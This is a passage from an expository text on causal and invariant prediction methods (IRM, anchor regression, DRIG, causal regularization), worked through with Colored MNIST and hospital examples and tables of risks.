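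For a binary Y, mean invariance is enough for calibrated probabilities, but the average error can still change. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, emphasize that an invariant predictor's loss can differ between environments. Suppose that in every hospital the risk of infection is 10% at low exposure and 50% at high exposure. The expected squared error of the correct probability is then 0.09 at low exposure and 0.25 at high exposure. If the share of highly exposed patients rises from 20% to 80%, the average error rises from 0.122 to 0.218, even though no forecast based on exposure alone could be more accurate.

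## Invariant Risk Minimization and learned features

The methods so far all select or weight features that somebody chose to measure, such as exposure and blood readings. Images and text supply only raw inputs, and a single pixel or word position is hardly ever a cause of the label. Kamath and colleagues doubt that the pixels of an image have a meaningful causal graph, though the latent variables behind them, such as the shape of an animal, may have one.

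In Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in red or green, choosing a subset of the inputs can't separate shape from color. Each image has 14 × 14 pixels with a red and a green value each, or 392 numbers. Suppose the shape of the digit has a stable relation to the label and the color does not. A red digit appears only in the red values and a green digit only in the green ones, so any subset that shows the shape also reveals the color. Adding the two values of each pixel produces a gray image, which keeps the shape and loses the color. The stable feature is therefore a function of the inputs, which ICP can't find because it only searches over subsets of them.

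The same thing can happen if the hospital database has only two columns, the sum X1 + X2 and the difference X1 − X2 of exposure (X1) and blood reading (X2). Across hospitals A, B and C, ICP rejects every feature set and returns nothing, although adding the two columns and halving the result gives exposure exactly.

### One predictor for every environment

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), proposed in 2019, tries to learn the right function from the data. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw inputs into features, and a function w, which turns those features into a prediction. Writing Rₑ for the risk in environment e, IRM solves this problem:

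minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w(Φ(X))) over Φ and w, where w must be the best possible function of Φ(X) in every training environment

A representation that includes color fails the condition if the relation between color and label varies across environments, because the optimal w then differs between them. Among the representations that meet the condition, IRM selects the one with the lowest training error.

For the usual losses, the condition is mean invariance given the representation. Under squared error, the best prediction for cases with Φ(X) = z in environment e is Eₑ[Y | Φ(X) = z]. One function w can be best everywhere only if these conditional means agree wherever z occurs in more than one environment. Conversely, if they agree, their common value is the w we need. With logistic loss and labels −1 and 1, the best output is the log-odds

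log[(1 + m)/(1 − m)], where m = Eₑ[Y | Φ(X) = z]

Each value of m gives a different output, so w is again shared exactly when the conditional means are shared. Kamath and colleagues write out this proof and stress that it requires w to range over all functions.

### The practical version

The condition on w is itself an optimization problem in each environment, which makes IRM hard to train. IRM's inventors therefore proposed IRMv1, which allows w only to multiply by a number. The representation then produces the prediction f(X) directly, and the objective is

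Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The IRMv1 penalty is zero when no rescaling of the predictions would lower the error in any environment. When the penalty's weight λ is 0, IRMv1 is pooled regression.

IRMv1 relaxes IRM in two ways. It replaces a strict condition by a penalty of finite weight, and it checks much less. For squared error the slope is proportional to

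Eₑ[(f(X) − Y) f(X)]

A zero slope requires the residual to be uncorrelated with the prediction. This is weaker than mean invariance, which requires the residual to be uncorrelated with every function of the prediction. It is also weaker than the condition in environment-invariant least squares, which requires the residual to be uncorrelated with each feature in use. Kamath and colleagues prove that letting Φ produce several features and w be any linear function of them allows exactly the same predictors, so this change does not strengthen the condition. Here, "linear IRM" means the version with the strict condition and a linear w, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

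### Colored MNIST in two bits

In Colored MNIST, the label indicates whether the digit is 5 or higher, but a random 25% of labels are flipped. The color matches the resulting label in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% at deployment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports deployment accuracy of 17% for a network trained on the pooled data and 67% for IRMv1. The best possible accuracy from shape alone is 75%.

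Kamath and colleagues reduce the benchmark to two bits so that they can calculate the solutions exactly. Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The digit feature X1 is Y with its sign flipped with probability α. The color X2 is Y with its sign flipped with probability βₑ, which depends on the environment. The two sign flips are independent given Y. The loss is half the squared error, so always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5.

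With α = 0.25 and color noise of 0.1 and 0.2 in training, pooled regression predicts 0.89 when both features are 1, but −0.31 when the digit feature is 1 and the color is −1. Its prediction has the same sign as the color whenever the two features disagree. Exact IRM predicts 0.5·X1. Pooled regression has a lower loss in both training environments, 0.17 and 0.27 compared with 0.375 for exact IRM. When the color noise is 0.9, the loss of pooled regression rises to 0.985, while the loss of the invariant predictor stays at 0.375. Linear IRM finds the same invariant predictor here.

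It no longer does so when the digit feature is more reliable. Let α = 0.1, with color noise of 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 at deployment:

| Method | Prediction when X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | Prediction when X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | Training losses | Deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

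Linear IRM depends on color more than pooled regression does, although it is meant to remove color's influence. The paper reports 0.28 for pooled regression at deployment, but the predictions it lists give 0.30.

A calculation that Léon Bottou sent to Kamath and colleagues explains why. Write the predictor as f = w1X1 + w2X2, and let b = 1 − 2βₑ, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The slope is zero when

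w1² + w2² + 1.6b·w1w2 = 0.8w1 + b·w2

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 1.6w1w2 = w2. This holds if w2 = 0, which gives the invariant predictor 0.8·X1 or the constant 0, or if w1 = 0.625, which gives w2 = ±0.33. The solution with w2 = 0.33 yields the predictions in the last row of the table and has the lowest training loss of the four solutions.

The predictor's errors cancel within each environment. When it predicts 0.29, the true mean of Y is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so the prediction is too low. When it predicts 0.96, the true means are 0.95 and 0.93, so the prediction is slightly too high. No single rescaling corrects both errors, and the penalty is zero. A function w that could adjust the two predictions separately would reveal the problem.

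Kamath and colleagues prove that any two environments of this kind already determine all the solutions, so adding more does not help. Linear IRM still chooses the wrong solution as long as the color noise is below 0.28 in every training environment. The extra solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854, which is why they did not appear in the original benchmark, where α = 0.25. A similar failure occurs with logistic loss.

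The results were less clear for neural networks trained on the corresponding images. Over 100 repetitions with random training settings, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 did much better than pooled training on the original benchmark, but about the same as pooled training on the images that match the counterexample. Imperfect optimization and the way the network mixes shape and color may explain the difference from the theory. IRMv1 failed more clearly when Kamath and colleagues gave the network separate inputs for shape and color and made color the stable feature.

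They also criticize how IRM's inventors chose the settings for IRMv1. The inventors included the deployment environment when comparing networks and picked the one that did best, which an analyst can't do in practice. With settings chosen from the training environments alone, IRMv1 did worse at deployment on the original benchmark than always predicting 0.

Sampling error causes a further difficulty because sample means differ slightly between environments even when a predictor is exactly invariant in the population. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing the noise levels of three environments by at most 0.005. Linear IRM then had no solution except the constant 0. IRMv1 was hardly affected at a moderate λ, but it also collapsed to 0 at a large λ. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

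### An invariant predictor that is not causal

In the two-bit model, Y produces both features, so the digit feature is an effect of Y and the predictor that exact IRM finds, (1 − 2α)·X1, is anticausal. ICP would accept the empty set and correctly return no causes, since Y has no parents. IRM, like environment-invariant least squares, instead seeks the most accurate invariant predictor.

The invariance of the digit feature does not come from a fixed mechanism of Y given its parents. It requires both P(Y) and P(X1 | Y) to stay the same. If π is the share of cases with Y = 1 and α = 0.25, Bayes' rule gives

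P(Y = 1 | X1 = 1) = 0.75π / (0.75π + 0.25(1 − π))

This is 0.75 when π = 0.5, but 0.96 when π = 0.9. The difference comes from label shift, which changed the meaning of a positive diagnostic test in the same way. The training data don't show this dependence on π, because π is 0.5 in both environments.

The benchmark can also be built in the opposite causal order. Kamath and colleagues mention that their experiments draw the image first and then flip the label with probability α, which gives the same joint distribution but makes the digit a cause of Y. If 90% of the images at deployment show high digits, P(Y = 1 | X1 = 1) is still 0.75, so the predictor needs no correction, as with the annotated digits at the post office.

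"Invariant Risk Minimization" ties invariance to causes by considering many more environments than the training data contain. These environments come from all interventions that leave the mean of Y given its parents unchanged, keep the variance of Y finite and create no cycles. The paper states that a predictor is invariant across all of them if and only if it uses only the parents of Y. The two-bit example is consistent with this. If Y causes the digit feature, the environments include one where people write less legibly, so that α rises, and there 0.5·X1 is no longer the best predictor of Y from X1.

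*Invariant Risk Minimization* discusses the causal direction between image and label through a dialogue between two fictional students. One rejects Schölkopf's anticausal reading of digit recognition and treats most image labels as annotators' judgments, in which case pooled training has a good chance of working. The other gives the example of an X-ray labeled with a biopsy result. The image did not produce that label, so the problem may be anticausal, and the student expects a search for invariance to help more. If the students are right, IRM is most useful in problems where its predictor may well rely on effects of Y, and where the analyst has to ask whether P(Y) will change.

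### Too few environments

The two-bit model has a single unstable feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with many in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label is −1 or 1 with fixed probabilities, and it produces some stable features and d unstable ones. All the features are normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. The means and variances of the unstable features depend on the environment. The analyst sees only a function of all the features, such as an image, but has unlimited data.

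If that function is linear, then except in degenerate cases, IRM finds the best predictor from the stable features if and only if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, some combination of unstable features has the same relation to the label in every training environment.

An example with two unstable features and two training environments shows how this happens. Let both labels be equally common and every feature have variance 1. Among cases with label 1, the unstable features have means 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in the other. Their sum has mean 4 and variance 2 in both environments, and it contributes 4 times its value to the log-odds of the label in both, so it passes IRM's test. Suppose the only stable feature has mean 1 among the same cases. A predictor that uses this feature alone is wrong in 16% of cases. Adding the sum lowers the error rate to 0.1%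 in both training environments, so IRM includes it. In a new environment where the unstable features have means −1 and −3, the resulting predictor is wrong in 99% of cases. A third training environment with means 1 and 1 would have ruled out the sum.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that when there are too few environments for the number of unstable features, a predictor can pass IRM's test and outperform the stable predictor while using only unstable features. An image may have hundreds of unstable features, and few studies have data from hundreds of hospitals. "Invariant Risk Minimization" gives a sufficient number of environments that also grows with the dimension of the data, but reports that two were often enough in its experiments.

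The result for nonlinear functions is more pessimistic. The proof constructs a predictor using a ball around the mean of each training environment that contains nearly all of that environment's cases. The predictor uses only the stable features inside the balls and does the same as pooled training outside them. Its penalty under IRMv1 shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features, so with many of them it looks almost perfectly invariant. If a new environment's mean is far enough from those of the training environments, nearly all of its cases lie outside the balls, where the predictor has all the faults of pooled training. If the correlations have also reversed, it can be wrong in more than 97% of cases.

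This construction proves that a nearly perfect score on IRMv1's objective does not guarantee good predictions in new environments. It does not show that training a network would find such a predictor. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their own results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in risk between environments. They conclude that if the environments varied enough to prevent the failure, pooled training would work about as well as IRM.

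### Which shifts give IRM an advantage

Ahuja and colleagues compare how much data IRM and pooled training need under different kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, both methods approach the same predictor, and they need about the same number of training examples when the class of possible predictors is large.

Pooled training generally gives the wrong coefficients, however much data there is, if the features include effects of Y or if a hidden variable affects both Y and a feature. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that a version of IRM gets within √ε of the right coefficients with a number of samples that grows as 1/ε². The proof assumes sufficiently varied environments, and the number required grows as nᵖ for polynomials of degree p in n features. For these models, the choice between pooled training and IRM therefore depends on the causal structure and on whether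 the analyst has enough such environments.

They tested the prediction with four versions of Colored MNIST. In the covariate-shift version, the digit fixes the label, and color is correlated with it only because of how they selected the images. In the anticausal version, which is the original benchmark, the label determines the color up to some noise. In the confounded version, color depends on the same random variable that flips the labels. The hybrid mixes the last two mechanisms. They chose the penalty weight using validation data from the training environments. The table gives the percentage of errors at deployment:

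| Version | Pooled, 1,000 cases | IRM, 1,000 cases | Pooled, 60,000 cases | IRM, 60,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47 | 43 | 8 | 10 |
| Anticausal | 78 | 77 | 72 | 33 |
| Confounded | 65 | 66 | 68 | 45 |
| Hybrid | 65 | 67 | 60 | 33 |

With plenty of data, the results match the prediction. With 1,000 cases, IRM had no advantage even in the anticausal version, and both methods performed close to chance under covariate shift, where the digit alone would have been enough. IRM's 45% error in the confounded version is only slightly better than chance. The benchmark also favors IRM because it has a single unstable feature whose correlation with the label reverses at deployment.

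These results help explain a disappointing finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors. They compared methods on a range of benchmarks and found that carefully tuned pooled training was still the state of the art. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many of these data sets are close to covariate shift, because people labelled the images in much the same way in every environment. They add that the environments may overlap too little. If one contains photographs of birds and another contains sketches, even the right representation may place them too far apart to compare.

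### Repairs and guarantees

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) traces the failure of IRMv1 to the way it compares environments. Exact IRM requires the mean of Y given the prediction to equal the same function of that prediction in every environment, which is the only reason the means agree. Under squared error, the linear version instead requires E[f(X)Y] = E[f(X)²]. Both sides can change between environments, so the equation can hold in all of them without anything staying fixed.

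They propose to hold the mean prediction given the label, E[f(X) | Y], constant across environments. The linear form of this condition requires E[f(X)Y] to be the same in all of them. In the two-bit counterexample, E[f(X)Y] is 0.8w1 + 0.6w2 in one training environment and 0.8w1 + 0.5w2 in the other. These are equal only if w2 = 0, so a single linear equation removes the color, and minimizing the training loss then gives the correct predictor, 0.8·X1. In general, the method still needs more environments than there are unstable features.

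The condition is similar to the conditional invariance penalty for anticausal problems, and it suits features that Y causes. Huh and Baidya note that their analysis also covers stable features that cause Y, as long as P(Y) is the same in every environment. If the mix of digits changes and the digit causes the label, E[X1 | Y] changes too, and the condition rejects a feature that IRM would rightly keep. An analyst who replaces IRM with this method therefore assumes either that Y causes the stable features or that P(Y) is the same in every environment.

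Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, defend exact IRM. They suppose that the inputs consist of a part X1 and the rest, and that the possible environments are all the distributions with a given P(Y | X1). They prove that exact IRM then minimizes the worst-case risk under these conditions:

- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all possible environments.
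- The training environments together cover all values of X1.
- The representation has more dimensions than X1.
- Y given X1 has a continuous density, or for classification, at least two labels are possible at every value of X1.

The theorem assumes distributional invariance and does not apply to IRMv1. The main difficulty is the condition on representations. In the earlier example, the sum of two unstable features violated this condition. Toyota and Fukumizu write that nobody has yet found conditions on the training data that would ensure it holds in their setting.

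The class of possible environments also matters. Kamath and colleagues construct a narrower class in which exact IRM identifies all the invariant predictors but still selects a poor one. Two features, X1 and X2, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 and 0.3·X2 given X2. The distribution of X1 never changes, so the predictor 0.3·X1 always has a loss of 0.47. X2 is rarely 0 in the training environments, so it is more informative there and IRM selects 0.3·X2. But in other environments in the class, X2 is almost always 0, and the loss of 0.3·X2 approaches 0.5, the loss from always predicting 0. Toyota and Fukumizu's class is so broad that only functions of X1 are invariant across it, which rules out a competing invariant predictor such as 0.3·X2.

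### Uses in 2026

Recent papers use IRM as a component in systems for other tasks. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (January 2026) builds on IRM to edit language models that also process images. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) adds an IRM step to a method that generates outcomes under hypothetical interventions. The method's error bound contains the usual terms for estimation error and a separate term for the error added by enforcing stability across environments.

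Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, write that researchers designed IRM and related methods mainly for classifying images and tabular data. They know of no earlier adaptation to language models that generate text one token at a time and learn through a small set of added weights. Text generation complicates the theory above because the token that is Y in one prediction becomes part of X in the next.

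## When the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error

ICP and IRM search for predictors that remain valid when the environment changes, but a predictor can have the same error in every environment and still be bad. If an analyst predicts severity from exposure (X1) and then adds or subtracts 3 depending on a coin toss, the expected squared error is 1 + 9 = 10 in every hospital. A predictor whose error varies can also be better than a stable one in every environment. If the noise variance s² of the hospitals' instruments lies between 0 and 2, the error of (X1 + X2)/2 varies between 0.25 and 0.75, while the causal predictor X1 always has an error of 1.

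The usual argument for the causal predictor concerns worst-case risk, which is a predictor's largest expected error across a specified class of environments.

### The theorem and its proof

The simplest version has four premises:

1. In every environment of the class, Y = f(parents of Y) + U, with the same function f. The noise U is independent of the parents and has mean zero and variance σ².
2. The features include all parents of Y, and the analyst knows f.
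3. The loss is squared error.
4. The class contains an environment in which all features other than the parents are pure noise, independent of Y and its parents.

Under these premises, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than f:

1. The causal predictor f misses by U, so its error is σ² in every environment, and its worst-case risk is σ².
2. Let g be any other predictor, which may use all the features. In the environment of premise 4, hold the non-parents at some fixed values. This turns g into a function of the parents alone and does not change the distribution of Y and its parents. The best function of the parents is f, so the error of g is at least σ².
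3. This is true for all values of the non-parents, so the average error of g in that environment is also at least σ².

In the hospital example, premise 4 describes an instrument that shows random numbers. Only the effects of Y need to be replaced by noise. Features upstream of the parents can stay as they are because, for instance, crowding adds no information about severity once exposure is known.

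Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a more general version that requires neither additive noise nor a causal graph. It applies to any feature set S and the class of all environments that share the same P(Y | features in S) and meet a technical condition on densities. For each environment in the class, the proof constructs another with the same joint distribution of Y and S but with the remaining features independent of both. Any predictor's error in the constructed environment is at least as large as the error of the best predictor from S in the original one. Toyota and Fukumizu use essentially the same proof and extend the result to classification with cross-entropy loss, where the class probabilities given S have the lowest worst-case risk.

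The general version of the theorem does not require the predictors to be causes of Y. If S is {X1, X2} and the class contains only environments that keep P(Y | X1, X2) fixed, then (X1 + X2)/2 has the lowest worst-case risk when s² = 1. The parents of Y are special because P(Y | parents) stays the same under every intervention that does not act on Y. Du and Xiang state the result for the causal predictor under the condition that interventions do not act on Y, and it fails when the mechanism of Y shifts.

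Without additive noise, the theorem can also hold trivially. Suppose the variance of severity grows without limit as exposure increases, and the class includes hospitals with arbitrarily high exposure. Every predictor then has infinite worst-case risk, so the causal predictor ties with all the others.

Ties can also occur in less extreme cases. Suppose the class contains only hospital A (v = s² = 1) and a hospital whose broken instrument shows 0 for everyone. The predictor X1 + X2/3 has an error of 0.67 in hospital A and 1 in the other. The causal predictor X1 has an error of 1 in both. The two predictors tie for the lowest worst-case error, but nobody should prefer X1, because it does worse in hospital A and no better in the other.

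Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that any useful guarantee for an unseen environment requires assuming something like a fixed P(Y | S) there.

### Bounded shifts

Premise 4 often allows for much more change than an analyst expects. A hospital may buy a less precise instrument, but hardly one that shows random numbers. The error of the old average (X1 + X2)/2 is

(1 + s²)/4

which stays below the causal predictor's error of 1 until s² exceeds 3. At s² = 9 it reaches 2.5. A calibration error of c in the instrument, with s² = 1, gives an error of 0.5 + c²/4, so the break-even point is a reading about 1.4 too high or too low.

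An analyst who can put an upper bound M on s² can do better than either predictor. The combination (1 − w)X1 + wX2 has an error of

(1 − w)² + w²s²

This is largest at s² = M, where the best weight is w = 1/(1 + M) and the error is M/(1 + M). No predictor can do better in the hospital with s² = M, so the predictor with this weight has the lowest worst-case error. That error is below 1 for every finite M, so the causal predictor is the best choice only in the limit where the instrument's noise can be arbitrarily large.

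| Predictor | s² = 1 | s² = 3 | s² = 9 | s² = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.50 | 7.75 |
| 0.75·X1 + 0.25·X2, best for M = 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 2.44 |
| 0.9·X1 + 0.1·X2, best for M = 9 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

The bound M does not have to be accurate. A predictor designed for M has a lower error than X1 as long as s² is below 2M + 1, so it is still the better choice if the instrument's noise variance is twice what the analyst allowed for.

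How often a bad environment occurs also matters. If a share q of hospitals has s² = 9 and the rest have s² = 1, the average error of (X1 + X2)/2 is 0.5 + 2q, which is below 1 when fewer than a quarter of the hospitals have the noisy instrument. The worst-case criterion does not depend on q, which seems right if a single failure would be a disaster but overcautious if errors add up.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors. In their model, an effect feature is γ·Y plus noise, and γ varies at random between environments. If γ averages zero, the causal predictor's average error in new environments is no higher than that of pooled regression. If γ has a nonzero average, the causal predictor has the lower average error only when γ varies enough. For example, suppose X2 := γY + W and an analyst learns the predictor (X1 + X2)/2 in hospitals with γ = 1. If γ averages 1 among new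 hospitals, this predictor's average error there is 0.5 plus half the variance of γ. The causal predictor's error is 1, so it is better once the variance exceeds 1.

The causal predictor's advantage depends on having few training environments. Pooled regression finds the linear predictor with the lowest average error over the training hospitals, and the causal predictor is one of the candidates. With data from enough hospitals of the same kind as the future ones, pooled regression therefore cannot be worse on average than the causal predictor.

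### Anchor regression

In practice, the analyst rarely knows a bound like M. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, take the directions of possible shifts from the training data and leave only their size to the analyst. The method requires an anchor, a recorded variable that nothing else in the model affects, such as the hospital or the date. If the anchor is the hospital and all variables have an overall mean of zero, anchor regression chooses the linear predictor that minimizes

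(average variance of the residuals within hospitals) + γ · (average squared mean residual of a hospital)

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is pooled regression. With γ = 0, differences between hospital means don't affect the estimate. As γ grows, the estimate approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, if that estimate is unique. The calculation is no harder than least squares on transformed data.

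Their main theorem assumes a linear model in which the anchor adds a term to some of the equations. Under this model, the quantity above equals the predictor's worst-case risk over a class of shift interventions. These shifts have the same directions as the ones the anchor caused in training, and γ limits their squared size.

For example, suppose the instruments in half the training hospitals read 1 too high and those in the other half read 1 too low, with v = s² = 1. Anchor regression gives the reading a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and exposure the rest. Its worst-case risk over all calibration errors up to √γ in either direction is (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). With γ = 8, the reading gets a weight of 0.1 and exposure 0.9, and the risk is at most 0.9 for calibration errors up to about 2.8.

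The method also works with hidden common causes. In an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, translated here to the hospital, the equations are

X := A + H + noise, Y := X + 2H + noise

where X is exposure, H is unrecorded frailty, and A is 1 or −1 depending on the district. H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal slope is 1, but pooled regression gives 1.67. The table shows the expected squared errors in a new district where A is replaced by a fixed shift t:

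| Slope | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (γ = 0) | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| 1.67 (pooled regression, γ = 1) | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| 1.29 (γ = 5) | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| 1 (causal, γ → ∞) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal slope is the best of the four only when the shift exceeds about 3.5, although shifts in training never exceeded 1. Its error is also stable only under shifts in exposure. If frailty rises by t instead, the error is 5 + 4t² for the causal slope and 3 + t² for a slope of 2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal slope is worse than the three alternatives for shifts of any size.

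Anchor regression can also be interpreted without a causal model. If the data are normally distributed, it minimizes a quantile of the mean squared error given the anchor. An analyst who doubts the causal model can therefore treat γ as a choice of how bad an environment to prepare for, among environments like those in training.

### Changes in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. Hospitals A and C differ in instrument precision (s² = 1 and 4), but all their variables have mean zero. The mean residual is therefore zero for every linear predictor, so the penalty has no effect and anchor regression returns the pooled predictor for any γ ≥ 1.

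Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that also uses differences in variance, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It minimizes

(lowest risk in any training environment) + γ · (average amount by which the environments' risks exceed the lowest)

The theory assumes a linear model with the same coefficients in every environment and a reference environment where every linear combination of the noise terms has its smallest average square. DRIG is ordinary regression in the reference environment when γ = 0 and pooled regression when γ = 1. With two environments, it approaches the causal Dantzig, which compares average products between environments, as γ grows. If the environments differ only in means, DRIG gives the same predictor as anchor regression. If their variances also differ, DRIG protects against shifts in more directions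 than anchor regression does.

For hospitals A and C, hospital A is the reference. The risk in C exceeds the risk in A by 3b², where b is the weight on the reading. Averaging over the two hospitals gives a penalty of 1.5γb², so DRIG minimizes exactly the error that the predictor would have with an instrument of variance

s² = 1 + 1.5γ

Pooled regression (γ = 1) is therefore the best predictor for an instrument with s² = 2.5. Setting γ = 16/3 protects against all instruments up to s² = 9 and gives the weights 0.9 and 0.1 from the earlier table. The analyst still chooses how far to extrapolate, but the data show that the instrument is what varies.

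DRIG cannot protect against a noisier instrument if the training environments don't differ in instrument noise. Hospitals A and B, for example, differ only in exposure. The predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has the same error in both, so DRIG returns it for every γ.

### Causal regularization

DRIG's reference condition fails for hospitals B and C, because exposure varies more in B and the instrument is noisier in C. Shen and colleagues relax the condition by replacing the single reference with a group of environments. Berarducci and colleagues' method, causal regularization, removes the condition for two environments.

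Write R₁(β) and R₂(β) for the risks of a linear predictor with coefficients β in the two training environments. The obvious penalty would be R₁(β) − R₂(β), but this difference can be negative and may fall without limit as the coefficients grow. Berarducci and colleagues replace it with

D(β) = (β − β*)ᵀ |G| (β − β*)

G is the causal Dantzig's matrix of differences, β* is the causal Dantzig's solution, and |G| is G with its negative eigenvalues replaced by their absolute values. D therefore measures how far a predictor is from β* and gives more weight to directions in which the features changed more.

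They prove that a predictor's worst-case risk over a certain class of environments is

½(R₁(β) + R₂(β)) + (γ/2) · D(β)

The first term is the pooled risk. An environment belongs to the class if no linear combination of Y and the features has an average square above that combination's limit. The limit is the combination's average square across the two training environments, plus γ/2 times a measure of how much the environments differ in that combination. The residual Y − Xβ is one such combination, and its average square is the risk, so the risk can't exceed the residual's limit. The worst-case risk equals this limit because some distribution in the class reaches it.

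The parameter γ therefore sets how far beyond the training environments the guarantee extends. For hospitals A and C, D is 3b², and the guarantee covers instruments up to

s² = 2.5 + 1.5γ

The average variance in training is 2.5, and each unit of γ adds 1.5, half the difference between the two hospitals. With γ = 0 the method is pooled regression, so the values of γ are not comparable between methods:

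| Method | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ → ∞ | Differences it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | Regression after removing differences in means | Pooled regression | Instrumental-variable estimate, if unique | Means |
| DRIG | Regression in the reference environment | Pooled regression | Causal Dantzig, with two environments | Means and variances |
| Causal regularization | Pooled regression | Between the extremes | Generalized causal Dantzig | All average squares and products |

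For hospitals B and C, the predictor approaches X1 as γ grows. In an example by Berarducci and colleagues, X2 is an effect of Y in one environment and a cause of Y in the other, and the equation for Y also differs. The predictor's limit in this example has coefficients of about 1.27 and −0.19. It matches neither environment's mechanism, but the bound on worst-case risk still holds.

None of this determines which γ to use. Berarducci and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, picking the value with the smallest D on held-out training data. This measures how precisely the data determine β*, but not how different the next hospital will be. With unlimited data, it would select the largest available γ even if the next hospital were identical to the old ones. Shen and colleagues instead use data from the deployment environment. One extension of DRIG selects γ to suit that environment, and another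 combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones to set the degree of protection separately for different directions.

### Adding effects that do not shift

An analyst who knows which mechanisms can change, but not by how much, can still find the stable blanket if there are no hidden common causes and the mechanism of Y is fixed. According to Kostin and colleagues, the analyst starts with all the features and removes every child of Y whose own mechanism may shift, along with all of that child's descendants.

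The model must exclude the descendants even if their own mechanisms are stable. For example, if a nurse always copies the blood reading X2 into a chart in the same way, with occasional slips, the chart entry still becomes a less reliable sign of severity when the hospital buys a noisier instrument. A second blood test from an unchanged outside laboratory can stay in the model.

The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also applies to the stable blanket, but for a smaller class of environments than for the parents. The best predictor from the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk over all environments that keep P(Y | stable blanket) fixed.

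Kostin and colleagues give a linear example with two causes and two effects:

Y := X1 + X2 + U, X3 := Y + noise, X4 := Y + noise

All noise terms have variance 1. At deployment the means of X1, X2 and X3 have moved by t because of changes in their own mechanisms, while the mechanism of X4 is the same as before. The predictors come from the training data:

| Features used | Risk at deployment |
|---|---|
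| The parents, X1 and X2 | 1 |
| The stable blanket, X1, X2 and X4 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The stable blanket has half the risk of the causal predictor at every t. Using all features has even lower risk when t is below about 1.2, and it beats the causal predictor until t reaches about 2.4. However, the stable blanket's guarantee does not hold if the analyst is wrong to trust X4. If the mean of X4 shifts by c, the stable blanket's prediction moves by c/2 and its risk rises by c²/4, while the causal predictor is unaffected.

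The example also shows why ICP's output is not meant as a predictor. If two training environments differ only in X1, ICP returns {X1}, which is correct but incomplete. A prediction from X1 alone does not account for the change in X2, so its risk at deployment is 2 + t². A subset of the parents need not be invariant, even though the full set is. With the same training environments, IRM has no basis for dropping any feature, so it returns the predictor that uses all four.

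For prediction, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues test all feature sets for invariance, as ICP does, but then choose the accepted set with the lowest error on validation data. If all training environments are identical, this rule selects every feature, whereas ICP returns the empty set. Like environment-invariant least squares, the rule can exclude only features whose shifts showed up in training. In their simulations, it usually kept the effect features that nobody had intervened on.

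Anchor regression leads to a similar choice of features when the shifts are very strong. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* sets γ to 1,000 to imitate arbitrary shifts. According to the paper, the result should recover the stable blanket if the sample is large enough and the interventions are strong. The large γ removes effect features that the anchor has shifted but gives no reason to remove the others.

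With hidden common causes, the analyst may not be able to settle on a single set of features. Even someone who knows the whole graph and the shifted mechanisms can be left with up to 2^(d/4) candidate sets for d features, according to Kostin and colleagues. Adding another feature to any of these sets breaks its invariance, and which set predicts best depends on the distribution.

### A few labelled cases from the deployment environment

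A small number of labelled cases from the new hospital can help choose between candidate predictors. Kostin and colleagues study this for linear regression. The analyst has plenty of training data, n labelled deployment cases and a list of candidates, each fitted to the training data with a different feature set. They ask how much the candidates' risks must differ for the analyst to identify the best one from n cases.

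Simply choosing the candidate with the smallest error on the n cases is reliable, in general, only for differences of about

√(log(number of candidates)/n)

Their own procedure lowers this to about

log(number of candidates)/n

For example, with 16 candidates and a difference of 1/6, the formulas give about 100 cases for simple selection and 17 for the new procedure, ignoring constants that may be large.

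The procedure splits the labelled cases into two halves:

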